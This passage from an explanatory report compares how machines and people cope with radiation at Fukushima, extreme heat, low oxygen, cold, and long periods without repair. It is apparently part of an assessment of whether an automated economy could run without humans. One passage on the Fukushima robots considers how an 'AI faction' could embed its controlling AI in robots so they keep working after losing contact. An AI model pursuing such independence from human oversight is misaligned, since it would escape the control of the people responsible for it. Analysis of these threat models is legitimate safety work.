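| Second robot in Unit 1, 2015 | Failure of a separate camera, probably from radiation | 4–8 | 6–12 hours |
| Cleaning robot, 2017 | Cameras went dark, probably from radiation | About 80 | 38 minutes |
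| Scorpion, 2017 | Jammed track, probably from deposits | About 70 | 43 minutes |

Radiation probably caused two of the five failures, both times by damaging cameras. There is no good evidence that it damaged a processor or a motor in any of the five. Five cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and TEPCO recovered only the cleaning robot, so engineers could not take the other four apart to confirm why they failed.

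*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) notes that robots that break down may also block the path for later ones, which is why TEPCO left its own beside the route.

### Reaching the melted fuel, 2018–2026

In January 2018 TEPCO got the view of Unit 2 that Scorpion had missed, using a camera hung from a telescopic pipe, which had no tracks to jam. The images showed deposits and part of a fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that holds nuclear fuel, on the floor beneath the reactor (World Nuclear News, *Tepco surveys interior of unit 2 containment vessel*, 2018).

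Collecting the fuel has gone much more slowly. TEPCO had planned to start in 2021 with a robotic arm, but the arm was late, so the company used a simpler device like a fishing rod. TEPCO stopped the first attempt in August 2024 because workers had assembled the rod's pipes in the wrong order. In September the cameras at the tip stopped sending pictures, and TEPCO had to replace them. It collected a sample that November and another in 2025.

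TEPCO has removed two samples of melted fuel and debris from Fukushima, weighing about 0.9 grams together. That is about a billionth of the roughly 880 tonnes that remain in the three reactors.

The arm is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes. TEPCO postponed its use four times, according to Iwaki Minpo's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *日本福岛核电站燃料碎片取出作业推迟 报废前景不明* reported that a motor fault stopped an attempt planned for July 2026. The arm finally entered Unit 2 on 2 October 2026. It is due to spend about half a year cutting away obstacles with water jets and mapping the inside, and TEPCO expects to collect a few more grams in 2027, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*. TEPCO has delayed full-scale removal from the early 2030s to 2037 at the earliest.

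### Spot

Since 2022, crews at Fukushima have also used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot can climb stairs, walk over rubble and open doors, and it has placed radio relays around the buildings to stay in contact without a cable. These abilities address most of the problems that stopped Quince.

The evidence on Spot's radiation tolerance comes from its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics. The company says that testers at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave the robot 82 times the annual dose allowed for a person, that a later test elsewhere tripled this, and that the robot never failed. If the company meant the American limit for radiation workers, 0.05 Sv a year, the larger dose was about 12 Gy. That is close to the 11 Gy that broke the weakest memory module in LaBel and colleagues' tests. On the rail in Unit 2, Spot would absorb 12 Gy in nine minutes.

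The company also says that Spot has had no radiation problems at Fukushima, but it doesn't give the dose the robot has received there. Spot may tolerate far more than 12 Gy, but the tests don't show how much.

### Prepared and unprepared places

TEPCO has done better with the spent fuel in Unit 2's storage pool, in the same building. Radiation there is too high for people to work, so the company built a platform next to the building and put a crane through an opening in the wall. Operators run the crane from another building (Mail.ru, *Из второго блока «Фукусимы» начали извлекать ядерное топливо*). By mid-August 2026 the crane had removed the first seven of 587 spent fuel assemblies, and TEPCO hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2028 (The Japan Times, *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor*, 2026). TEPCO had already emptied the pools of Units 3 and 4.

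The crane has a clear path, and the fuel assemblies have a known shape and position, while the robots inside the containment vessel had to cross unmapped rubble. The crane still has some of the same problems, since damaged equipment in the pool could trap an assembly. But people spent years preparing the site, which was possible because the radiation outside the building was low enough for them to work.

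The robots also depended on people nearby. In 2017 workers inside the Unit 2 reactor building pushed the cleaning robot's guide pipe into the containment vessel and pulled it out, as TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017) shows. They worked behind shielding that reduced the dose rate to a few thousandths of a sievert per hour. If a hazard kept people away from the whole site, other robots would have to do this work.

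An AI faction could avoid one cause of these losses by putting the controlling AI inside the robot, so that the robot could keep working after losing contact. But the robot would then carry more processors and memory into the radiation, and memory is among the first parts to fail.

Radiation as strong as in Unit 2 is rare outside a wrecked reactor. In the heaviest fallout considered earlier, the outdoor dose rate would fall from 15 Gy per hour one hour after the explosion to 0.04 Gy per hour, the highest rate Quince measured, after about six days. A robot sent out then would take about three months to absorb the 12 Gy that Spot apparently survived. During those months, rubble, stairs and lost contact would probably stop more robots than radiation.

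## Can computers keep running in heat that kills people?

Computers can keep running in heat that kills people. A server's processor can work at 80 °C, and some of the newest AI servers accept cooling water at 45 °C. But many data centres fail in much milder heat. On 19 July 2022, temperatures in London reached 40 °C. Most Londoners were unharmed, but cooling systems failed at Google and Oracle data centres there, interrupting their cloud services.

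### How the body loses heat

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose all of it. The body's core stays near 37 °C, and heat flows out to the skin only if the skin is cooler, normally 35 °C or below. Filingeri and Koch Esteves (2025), in *How hot is too hot for people?*, describe the exchange with a balance equation:

M − W = K + R + C + E + S

M is the energy the body releases and W is the part that goes into mechanical work. The rest is heat, which the body loses by conduction (K), radiation (R), convection to the air (C) and evaporation of sweat (E). S is the heat it doesn't lose. If S stays above zero, the body keeps getting hotter, and heat stroke follows.

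In air hotter than the skin, radiation and convection carry heat into the body, so only sweat can cool it. Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. The wet-bulb temperature, which depends on both heat and humidity, is the lowest temperature a wet object can reach by evaporation. Skin at 35 °C therefore cannot lose any heat when the wet-bulb temperature is 35 °C.

A 70-kilogram body that produced 100 watts of heat and lost none of it would warm by about 1.5 °C an hour. It would go from 37 °C to 42 °C, which is usually lethal, in about three and a half hours. In practice this would take longer, because the skin would also warm and begin to lose some heat again.

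### Where the limit lies

In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, Sherwood and Huber (2010) proposed 35 °C as the highest wet-bulb temperature that people could survive for long, and said this could be off by a degree or two. The limit applies to a naked, soaking wet person resting in the shade in a gale. People can store heat for a few hours, but nights bring little relief because the wet-bulb temperature in humid heatwaves usually falls by only 2 to 3 °C.

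"An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress" (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) found no wet-bulb temperature above 31 °C in weather data from 1999 to 2008. It estimated that the world would have to warm by about 7 °C before some places passed 35 °C, and by 11 to 12 °C before the places where most people now live did. Researchers have since found a few weather-station readings above 35 °C, lasting an hour or so.

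Sherwood and Huber worked from physics and did not test anyone. Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) tested volunteers at Pennsylvania State University for *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*. The volunteers were 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 34, according to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*. Each swallowed a capsule that measured core temperature and transmitted the readings by radio, then pedalled in a climate chamber with about the effort of everyday chores.

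In three of the set-ups the air stayed at 36, 38 or 40 °C while the researchers raised the humidity every five minutes. In the other three they kept the moisture constant and raised the temperature by 1 °C every five minutes. They recorded the point at which each person's core temperature began to climb.

In a Pennsylvania chamber study, volunteers' core body temperature began to rise steadily at average wet-bulb temperatures of 30.3 to 31.0 °C in humid heat, but at only 25.8 to 27.8 °C in hot, dry air. The dry air was hotter and warmed their skin faster, and they did not sweat more to make up for it. The chamber had no sun and little wind, and people used to a hotter climate might tolerate more heat than these volunteers.

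As early as 1905, *The Hospital* reported in *The Influence of High Air-Temperatures* that body temperature rose continuously in still air above a wet-bulb temperature of about 88 °F (31 °C).

A person whose core temperature starts to rise in humid heat may still be many hours from death. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) exposed 12 volunteers to humid heat for up to nine hours at a time. Core temperature began to climb at an average of 32.3 °C wet-bulb. At 33.7 °C it rose steadily, and the researchers projected heat stroke within 10 hours. At 30.9 °C it rose so slowly that they projected heat stroke would take more than a day.

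Models of the body give different limits for human survival in heat. Vanos and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, put the limit below 35 °C, and lower still for older people, who sweat less. Kearney, Mitchell and Maloney (2026), in *HomoTherm*, compared four models for a naked person in a light breeze. Three gave limits above 37 °C if the person could sweat enough. The fourth, the kind that Vanos and colleagues used, gave 35 °C because it holds the skin at that temperature. In the other three, the skin gets hotter and so keeps losing heat, but the person's body temperature rises to that of a high fever.

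| Study | Wet-bulb temperature (°C) | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and Huber | 35 | Resting body can no longer lose heat |
| Vecellio and colleagues, humid air | 30.3–31.0 | Core temperature starts to climb |
| Vecellio and colleagues, dry air | 25.8–27.8 | Core temperature starts to climb |
| Meade and colleagues | 33.7 | Heat stroke projected within 10 hours |
| Vanos and colleagues, young adults | 25.8–34.1 | Modelled death after 3 to 6 hours |
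| Vanos and colleagues, older adults | 21.9–33.7 | Modelled death after 3 to 6 hours |
| Kearney and colleagues, three models | Above 37 | Modelled limit of survival |

The experiments are the better guide for people in ordinary clothes. At about 34 °C wet-bulb, a healthy young adult without air conditioning would probably have heat stroke within half a day.

### Why a chip does better

Heat flows from hotter things to cooler ones, at a rate roughly proportional to the temperature difference. Air at 45 °C therefore heats skin at 35 °C but still cools a chip at 80 °C.

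Hot air makes a chip's cooling less effective. A chip at 80 °C is 55 °C hotter than the air in a 25 °C room, but only 35 °C hotter than air at 45 °C. In the hotter air, the same heat sink and fan would remove only 64 per cent as much heat, so the fan would have to blow harder or the chip would have to slow down.

If cooling stops completely, a chip overheats much faster than a person because it produces far more heat for its weight. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the example of a 25-kilogram computer module that produces 5 kilowatts of heat. Without cooling, it would warm by 0.4 °C a second, roughly a thousand times faster than the body in the earlier calculation, and use up a 25 °C safety margin in about a minute. The example is for hardware in orbit, but a dense server on the ground would also overheat within minutes. Its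 processors would then slow down and switch themselves off, normally without lasting damage.

### Temperature ratings

Most processors slow down when some part of the chip reaches about 95 to 105 °C, and shut off if it gets much hotter. Memory is more sensitive. Ordinary memory chips need to refresh their data twice as often above 85 °C, and makers usually rate them only up to 95 °C.

These limits apply to the chip, and the air entering a server has to be much cooler. ASHRAE, an American engineering society that publishes data centre guidelines, recommends 18 to 27 °C. It also sorts servers into classes by the range of air temperatures they can tolerate.

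| ASHRAE class | Allowable temperature of air entering the server (°C) |
|---|---|
| H1 (densely packed, air-cooled) | 5–25 |
| A1 | 15–32 |
| A2 | 10–35 |
| A3 | 5–40 |
| A4 | 5–45 |

A class A4 server could work in air at 45 °C, but the densest air-cooled machines need air no warmer than 25 °C. Makers of powerful AI servers have therefore turned to liquid cooling, which pumps water or another coolant through metal plates on the chips. Water carries away so much more heat than air that it can cool chips even when warm. SuperMUC, a supercomputer that opened near Munich in 2012, could use water at up to 45 °C.

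Nvidia's AI servers now accept coolant at 45 °C, according to two Czech accounts of a CNBC report, Patria.cz's *Vedra testují digitální infrastrukturu* and Euro.cz's *Vedra, z nichž se potí i datová centra*. A person could not survive long in a bath at that temperature. Each extra degree of coolant temperature can cut the energy used for cooling by about 4 per cent.

Chips made of silicon carbide tolerate far more heat than ordinary silicon chips. NASA engineers ran simple, uncooled silicon-carbide circuits in a chamber that reproduced the surface of Venus, at about 460 °C and more than 90 times the air pressure on Earth. The circuits worked for three weeks in the first long test and for 60 days in a later one. But each had at most a few hundred transistors, while an AI processor has tens of billions, so they could read a sensor on Venus but could not run a large AI model.

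### Heat and wear

A chip that works at 80 °C will not last as long as one at 60 °C, because heat speeds up many of the processes that wear it out, such as the slow drift of metal atoms along its wires. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius formula:

Increase in failure rate = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the process depends on temperature, and is commonly assumed to be 0.7 electronvolts (eV). k is 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin, so 60 °C is 333 and 80 °C is 353. Eₐ / k is then about 8,120, and 1/333 − 1/353 is about 0.00017. Their product is 1.38, and e^1.38 is about 4, so the chip would fail about four times as often at 80 °C as at 60 °C.

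If 1 per cent of chips failed each year at 60 °C, 4 per cent would fail each year at 80 °C. After five years, 18 per cent would have failed instead of 5 per cent. At 100 °C the formula gives a failure rate about 14 times the rate at 60 °C, and half the chips would fail in less than five years. These results depend heavily on the activation energy. At 0.3 eV, raising the temperature from 60 to 80 °C would less than double the failure rate.

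Records from working data centres show a weaker effect. In 2007, Google engineers studied more than 100,000 hard drives and found that warmer drives did not fail more often, except at the highest temperatures. In 2012, University of Toronto researchers examined failure records from Google and other operators and found that disk errors rose with temperature, but more slowly than the Arrhenius formula predicts, while memory errors showed no clear link. One likely reason is that many failures have causes that heat doesn't speed up, such as manufacturing defects. But these records come mostly from disks and memory in ordinary machine rooms, so they are weak evidence about processors that run at their limit for years.

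The battery is another weak point in robots. Makers of lithium-ion batteries commonly advise against charging above about 45 °C and discharging above about 60 °C. A robot could therefore work outdoors in heat that would kill a person, though it might have to recharge somewhere cooler.

### Getting the heat out of the building

Liquid cooling only carries heat away from the chips. The building still has to release that heat outdoors, which takes more power in hot weather, according to *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026). The simplest device for releasing the heat is a dry cooler, in which fans blow outdoor air over pipes of warm water. It might cool the water to within 5 to 8 °C of the air temperature, so it could supply water at 45 °C until the air outside reached about 37 to 40 °C.

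A cooling tower evaporates some of the water to cool the rest, much as sweat cools skin, so the wet-bulb temperature limits towers as well as people. A good tower can cool water to within about 4 °C of the wet-bulb temperature. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, it would supply water at about 39 °C, which is far too warm for an older data centre that needs water at 20 °C but cool enough for servers that accept water at 45 °C. A data centre with such servers could run on evaporation alone in air where even a naked, wet, resting person could not keep cool.

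Older data centres would need chillers, which work like refrigerators and can move heat into hotter surroundings. Chillers use more electricity as the temperature difference grows, and they shut down if it grows too large. *Techno-Economic Boundary Analysis of Small Modular Reactor Cogeneration for Hyperscale Data Center* (2026) models a chiller that runs on heat from a nuclear reactor. Its efficiency falls as the wet-bulb temperature rises. If the water that cools the chiller gets too warm, the salt solution inside could crystallise, so the chiller switches off in the model.

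Cooling towers also need a great deal of water. Loudoun County in Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) estimates that the county's water utility serves data centres with about 4,000 megawatts of computing equipment. If they all relied on evaporation, they would need 20 to 50 million gallons a day at the summer peak, probably more than the utility could spare. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 4,000 megawatts of heat would use about 38 million gallons a day, which is within that range.

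Critch listed drinking water among the resources that machines could do without. That is doubtful in hot places, at least for data centres that rely on evaporation for cooling, though some use seawater or treated sewage instead of drinking water.

### Where real data centres fail

Engineers choose cooling equipment for the hottest weather they expect at a site, so a heatwave that breaks local records can overload it. Data centres in the Gulf states keep running through summers above 45 °C, but 40 °C overloaded the cooling at some in London in July 2022. Oracle said that two cooling units had failed when they ran beyond their design limits. Google reported that several cooling systems, meant to back each other up, had failed together, and it shut down some machines to avoid damage.

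The same heat stopped the data centres of two London hospitals run by the Guy's and St Thomas' trust. The Russian site ServerNews reports in *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* that the failure cost £1.4 million, took six weeks to fix, and caused more than 100 delays in care and one missed organ transplant.

In June 2026, when temperatures in parts of Britain reached 35 °C or more, chillers broke down at Queen Alexandra Hospital's data centre in Portsmouth. The failure disrupted operating theatres and diagnosis, and the hospital postponed some appointments, according to ServerNews. Cooling can also fail in cold weather. In November 2025 a chiller fault at a data centre near Chicago halted trading at CME Group, a large futures exchange, for about ten hours.

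None of these failures shows that chips are fragile. In each case the cooling plant gave out first.

It is harder to say how many data centres are at risk. Hale (2026) says in *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* that rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water shortage put more than half of the world's capacity at risk, though capacity at risk may never fail. Another common figure, 79 per cent, comes from the climate-risk company First Street (*Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure*, The News International, 2026). It covers hazards such as floods, high winds and wildfires, so it is not an estimate of the danger from heat.

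Heat also threatens the power supply. Air conditioners and data centres draw more electricity on hot days, when power lines and cables can carry less. In Turin in May 2026, as temperatures reached about 38 °C, underground cables overheated and caused repeated power cuts, according to the two Czech reports.

People need much less cooling than AI servers do. A rack of Nvidia's recent AI servers gives off about 120 kilowatts, as much heat as 1,200 resting people. Sunlight and humid outside air make a hall full of people harder to cool, but a large data centre's cooling plant could still protect a great many. Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning could protect most of humanity, because billions of people could not afford it and any power cut would threaten lives.

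If a war cut off a city's electricity during such heat, people who depended on air conditioning would be in danger within hours. A data centre there could stay cool until its generators ran out of fuel, if its cooling plant and water supply still worked.

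## Do machines need air, warmth or moisture?

Computers don't need oxygen, and they may last longer without it. Servers that Microsoft kept in dry nitrogen on the seabed for two years failed about one-eighth as often as a comparison group on land. Cold weakens batteries and stiffens lubricants, but a running computer produces enough heat to stay warm. People need oxygen, but burning all the world's fossil fuel would use up less than 2 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

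### Project Natick

Microsoft's Project Natick tested whether data centres could work under the sea. The first vessel ran for 105 days in the Pacific in 2015. In spring 2018 the company lowered a second one, a steel tube the size of a shipping container, to the seabed 36 metres down off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Microsoft had filled it with dry nitrogen at normal air pressure. Seawater carried away the heat, and nobody touched the servers for 25 months.

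Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of the 855 servers under water broke, compared with eight of the 135 on land. Those failure rates, 0.7 and 5.9 per cent, agree with Microsoft's *Project Natick*, which puts the underwater rate at one-eighth of the land rate. However, Microsoft says the tube held 864 servers, and ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports that eight of them failed, which would make the underwater rate about one-sixth of the land rate. The ratio is uncertain because so few servers failed. On the first set of figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval puts the land rate at 3 to 24 times the underwater rate.

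Microsoft's team suspected that the main causes were the nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than oxygen does, and the absence of technicians who might bump the equipment. Data Center Dynamics adds another possible cause, the steady temperature of the sea. The land servers had none of these advantages, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

Microsoft has built no more undersea data centres, although Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centres, told Data Center Dynamics, "My team worked on it, and it worked." According to Samoa News' *AI companies look to the ocean*, the company gave no reason for stopping, but others have suggested reasons including environmental permits and the need to upgrade hardware quickly. Repairs are also difficult because an operator may have to raise a whole module to fix one computer (Fortune, 2026). At Orkney, raising the module took a barge, winches,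 unusually calm seas and a full day.

### China's undersea data centres

The Chinese company HiCloud has run an undersea data centre off the island of Hainan since December 2022, according to Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025). w.media's *Beneath the waves* (2025) reported the general manager's claim of "zero server failure" there. An employee later said the site had gone 40 months without a breakdown, but the company had not answered a request for operating data when Soha's *Phát hiện trung tâm dữ liệu 240 triệu USD dưới đáy biển* reported this. At Natick's failure rate, about 11 of every 1,000 servers would have failed in that time, so the claim is hard to accept without the data.

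HiCloud's second site, Lingang, is about 10 kilometres off Shanghai and gets most of its power directly from an offshore wind farm. *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* (Canakci, 2026) reports that the site began full commercial operation in May 2026 and has a capacity of 24 megawatts. However, China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) calls that capacity "planned", and w.media describes a first phase of 2.3 megawatts.

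The smaller figure is probably closer to what is running now. Knapp (2026) reports in *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* that the site has about 2,000 servers. At 2.3 megawatts, each would draw about 1.2 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a server. Soha also reports, from the project's assessment documents, that the site can discharge 150 litres of water a second, about 5 °C warmer than it came in. That flow would carry away about 3 megawatts of heat.

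These modules need no air but depend on their cables. A property consultant quoted by w.media noted that underwater sites have no emergency generators.

### Oxygen, moisture and temperature swings

Two metal contacts in a connector touch at only a few tiny points. Vibration and temperature changes rub these points together and expose fresh metal, which oxygen turns into a poorly conducting oxide. The resistance rises until the connection becomes unreliable. Manufacturers coat high-quality contacts with gold, which doesn't oxidise, but a thin coating can have pores or wear through.

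Moisture makes corrosion worse. In humid air, a thin film of water forms on circuit boards. Metal can dissolve from one conductor and grow across the film to the next, causing a short circuit. In 2016, researchers at Rutgers University and Microsoft compared disk failures in nine data centres and found that humidity mattered more than temperature. Humidity seemed to damage the disks' controllers and connectors more than the spinning platters.

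Swings in temperature crack solder because a chip and its circuit board expand by different amounts. Silicon grows by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius, and a typical board by about 16. If a chip 20 millimetres wide is soldered directly to a board and both warm by 50 °C, the board expands about 0.0065 millimetres more than the chip at each edge. The solder joints there, about a tenth of a millimetre high, bend by that amount with every swing. As a rough rule, the number of swings a joint can withstand falls with the square of their size, so a joint survives about four times as many swings if they are half as large.

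Some machines need gas, though not oxygen. The heads of a hard disk float on a cushion of gas a few nanometres above the platter. Makers usually rate ordinary drives only for altitudes up to about 3,000 metres, because thinner air supports the heads less well. Nitrogen works as well as air, and some manufacturers use helium. Solid-state drives have no heads, so they don't need the gas. Fans can't cool machines in a vacuum, so machines there have to lose heat by radiation.

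### Air that is too dry

Static electricity can build up in very dry air because surfaces lack the film of moisture that lets charge leak away. Someone walking across a carpet can reach about 1,500 volts in humid air and 35,000 volts in very dry air. A few hundred volts can destroy a sensitive chip, but people usually feel nothing below about 3,000 volts, so a technician can ruin a part without noticing. Natick's nitrogen was also dry, but no one was inside to generate static by walking.

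Data centre operators seem to fear damp more than static. Scientific American reports that many companies have built data centres in deserts partly because dry air lowers the risk of damage from humidity. Earthed floors and wrist straps control static cheaply, though a robot on rubber wheels would also build up charge and need its own earthing.

Some electric motors need moisture. They carry current through sliding blocks of graphite, called brushes, and graphite is slippery only when it holds some water vapour. In the 1940s, the brushes in high-flying aircraft wore out within hours because the air was too dry. Most modern robots use brushless motors, which avoid this problem.

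### Cold

| Item | Effect of cold |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial chips | Makers usually rate them down to 0 °C, and industrial versions down to −40 °C |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Charging below 0 °C can cause permanent damage, and at −20 °C a battery may deliver only about half its charge |
| Diesel fuel | Wax can block the filters a few degrees below zero, unless the fuel is a winter grade |
| Ordinary grease | Stiffens at around −20 to −30 °C, so motors have to work harder or stall |
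| Liquid-crystal displays | Respond slowly below about −20 °C and can freeze at −30 to −40 °C |

Transistors mostly work faster in the cold, so hobbyists speed up processors by cooling them with liquid nitrogen, which boils at −196 °C. A busy data centre produces far more heat than it needs, but if its power fails in cold weather, water in the cooling pipes can freeze and burst them.

Robots in very cold places often need heaters, which use power. NASA's Mars rover Spirit got stuck in sand in 2009 and could not tilt its solar panels towards the winter sun. NASA lost contact with it in March 2010, probably because the rover had too little power to keep its electronics warm.

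A lightly dressed person in freezing air may die within hours. Shivering weakens as the body's core cools, consciousness usually goes at around 30 °C, and the heart may stop below about 28 °C. Clothes change this dramatically. The heat a person loses, in watts, is roughly the skin area times the temperature difference, divided by the insulation:

Heat loss = A × (T_skin − T_air) / I

At −40 °C, a person with 1.8 square metres of skin at 33 °C, wearing Arctic clothing with an insulation of 0.7 m²K/W, loses 1.8 × 73 / 0.7, or about 190 watts. Someone walking briskly produces about 300 watts and stays warm, but someone at rest produces only 100 and needs a shelter or a very good sleeping bag. About 40 people spend each winter at the American station at the South Pole, where the average winter temperature is close to −60 °C. They depend on fuel flown in during the summer.

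Cold is easier for people to survive than humid heat, because no clothing helps in humid heat. Cold still kills people who lose their heating and have no warm clothes or fuel, but most computers could be restarted afterwards.

### How little oxygen is too little

Sea-level air is 20.9 per cent oxygen. The effect of breathing a lower percentage depends on the pressure of the oxygen, so each percentage can be matched to a height above sea level. The figures in the table are approximate and apply to healthy people who have had no time to adapt.

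| Oxygen at sea level | Same effect as a height of | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5% | 600 m | Nothing noticeable, though American workplace rules call lower levels oxygen-deficient |
| 16% | 2,200 m | Breathing and pulse quicken during exertion |
| 12–14% | 3,300–4,500 m | Judgement and coordination get worse |
| 8–10% | 5,900–7,400 m | Most people lose consciousness, within minutes at the lower end |
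| Below 6% | Over 9,400 m | Fainting within a minute or two, then death |

People can adapt to part of the low-oxygen range if the change is slow. Tens of thousands of people live in the mining town of La Rinconada in Peru, at about 5,100 metres, where the air provides the equivalent of 11 per cent oxygen at sea level.

A sudden loss of oxygen is much more dangerous because it gives no warning. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, and a person in pure nitrogen still exhales it normally. A technician who climbed into the Natick tube without airing it first would probably faint before noticing anything wrong.

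Fire also needs oxygen, and it can go out in air that people can still breathe. Many materials stop burning at about 15 or 16 per cent oxygen at normal pressure, and some data centres keep their halls at about 15 per cent to prevent fires. Staff can work there for limited periods, since the air feels like that at 2,700 metres. The flame in a gas turbine becomes unstable at about the same oxygen level. If oxygen in the atmosphere slowly fell to 15 per cent, gas-fired power stations would have trouble running, while most people could still breathe.

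### Could the atmosphere run out of oxygen?

Critch included atmospheric oxygen among the resources that an automated economy might exhaust. The atmosphere weighs about 5.15 × 10¹⁵ tonnes, and oxygen makes up 23 per cent of that by weight, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes. Burning fossil fuel releases about 37.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It takes about 1.4 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide, because the hydrogen in the fuel burns as well:

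37.5 × 1.4 × 32/44 ≈ 38 billion tonnes of oxygen a year

At that rate the oxygen would last about 31,000 years, but the fuel would run out much sooner. Burning 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, a high estimate of all the fossil fuel people might ever extract, would use 1.6 per cent of the oxygen and lower its share of the air from 20.9 to about 20.6 per cent. The carbon dioxide would do far more harm than the loss of oxygen, mainly by heating the planet.

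Photosynthesis adds roughly 300 billion tonnes of oxygen a year beyond what plants use themselves, and animals, microbes and fires consume nearly all of it. If photosynthesis stopped, this consumption would stop too once the food and wood were gone. Living things, soils and the sea hold roughly 3,500 billion tonnes of organic carbon, and rotting or burning all of it would use up less than 1 per cent of the atmosphere's oxygen. Slow reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would take millions of years to remove the rest. The oxygen would therefore last far longer than the 4,000 years obtained by dividing the atmosphere's stock by the amount added each year, because that calculation assumes consumption would continue at its present rate.

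Even if all the fossil fuel and organic matter burned, the air would still contain about 20.4 per cent oxygen, and people would have starved long before then.

### Which machines use oxygen

Machines use much more oxygen than people do, although Critch's list treats it as a human need. Burning fossil fuel uses about 15 times as much oxygen as everyone's breathing. A diesel generator uses about 0.7 kilograms to produce one kilowatt-hour, and a person uses about 0.8 kilograms a day. A 24-megawatt data centre running on diesel would use about as much oxygen as half a million people.

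Coal, gas and a little oil supplied almost 60 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Power stations that burn these fuels need oxygen, and so do the diesel generators that back up most data centres. Nuclear reactors, solar panels, wind turbines and hydroelectric dams do not need oxygen. Most nuclear plants still keep diesel generators, like those the tsunami flooded at Fukushima, to cool the fuel if the grid fails.

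### Where oxygen can run short

People die from lack of oxygen in enclosed spaces and on low ground. In January 2021 liquid nitrogen leaked inside a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and killed six workers. In August 1986 Lake Nyos, a volcanic lake in Cameroon, released a cloud of carbon dioxide that flowed down the valleys and killed about 1,700 people, some of them more than 20 kilometres away. Carbon dioxide is also poisonous at high concentrations. Large fires use up oxygen too, but carbon monoxide and heat usually kill people first.

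A war that damaged gas stores, cold-storage plants or the ventilation of underground shelters could cause deaths like these. The deaths would be local, and outdoors the wind would usually clear the gas within hours. A data centre in the same valley would keep running if its electricity came from elsewhere, but its backup generators might stall if it had to rely on them.

Oxygen can also run short in water, because the sea holds less than 1 per cent as much as the air. Warm water holds less oxygen than cold water, and Fortune lists oxygen loss among the possible effects of the warm water that undersea data centres discharge. That would harm fish and the people who eat them, but it would not affect the air people breathe.

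## How long do machines keep working without repair?

NASA launched Voyager 1 in 1977, and the probe was still sending data in October 2026, after 49 years without anyone touching it. A data centre full of commercial parts would not last nearly as long. Even with uninterrupted power and cooling, if 5 per cent of the remaining machines failed each year, about 60 per cent would be left after ten years. If 10 per cent failed each year, about 35 per cent would be left.

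### Voyager 1

NASA planned Voyager 1's mission to last five years (Wicho, *La NASA apaga otro instrumento de la Voyager 1*, 2026). The probe gets its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium. Its generators supplied about 470 watts at launch and now supply less than half of that. Their output falls by about 4 watts a year (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, 2026).

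Engineers have made up for Voyager 1's loss of power by switching equipment off in an order they agreed on years ago. On 17 April 2026 they shut down a particle detector that had worked almost without interruption since launch (Clarksville Online's *NASA Powers Down Voyager 1 Instrument to Extend Life of Interstellar Spacecraft* (2026)). According to NDTV's *NASA Shuts Off Key Instrument On Voyager 1*, the mission manager said that two of the original ten instruments still worked. In September engineers also switched from three devices that keep the probe warm to three that use less power. Otherwise they would have had to give up another instrument as early as summer 2027.

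Voyager 1's mission is nearing its end because of its power supply, as Brown (2026) says in *Voyager 1 isn't dying because anything failed*, but parts of the probe have failed too. In November 2023 it began sending unreadable data. The following March, engineers got one of its computers to send back a copy of its memory and found that one chip, holding about 3 per cent of that memory, had stopped working. No free space was large enough for the lost code, so they split it up, stored the pieces in different places and changed the rest of the program to find them. They had to wait about 45 hours for a reply to each command. Readable data returned in April 2024.

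In October 2026 NASA lost contact with Voyager 1 for two days. The signal came back before anyone had sent a command. One group of thrusters had gone offline, and the probe's computers had switched to the backups, as engineers had programmed them to do. NASA was still looking for the cause at the end of the month.

### Mars and the Moon

| Machine | Power | Planned life | Actual life | What ended it |
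|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity, Mars rover | Solar | 90 Martian days | 14 years | A dust storm blocked the sunlight |
| InSight, Mars lander | Solar | 2 years | 4 years | Dust covered its panels |
| Curiosity, Mars rover | Plutonium | 2 years | Over 13 years | Still working in 2025 |
| Vikram, Indian Moon lander | Solar | 14 days | 12 days | Lunar night |

In June 2018 a storm cut the energy from Opportunity's solar panels to 22 watt-hours a day, a few per cent of the normal amount. NASA sent more than a thousand commands over the next eight months and then gave up. Curiosity worked through the same storm because its generator doesn't need sunlight.

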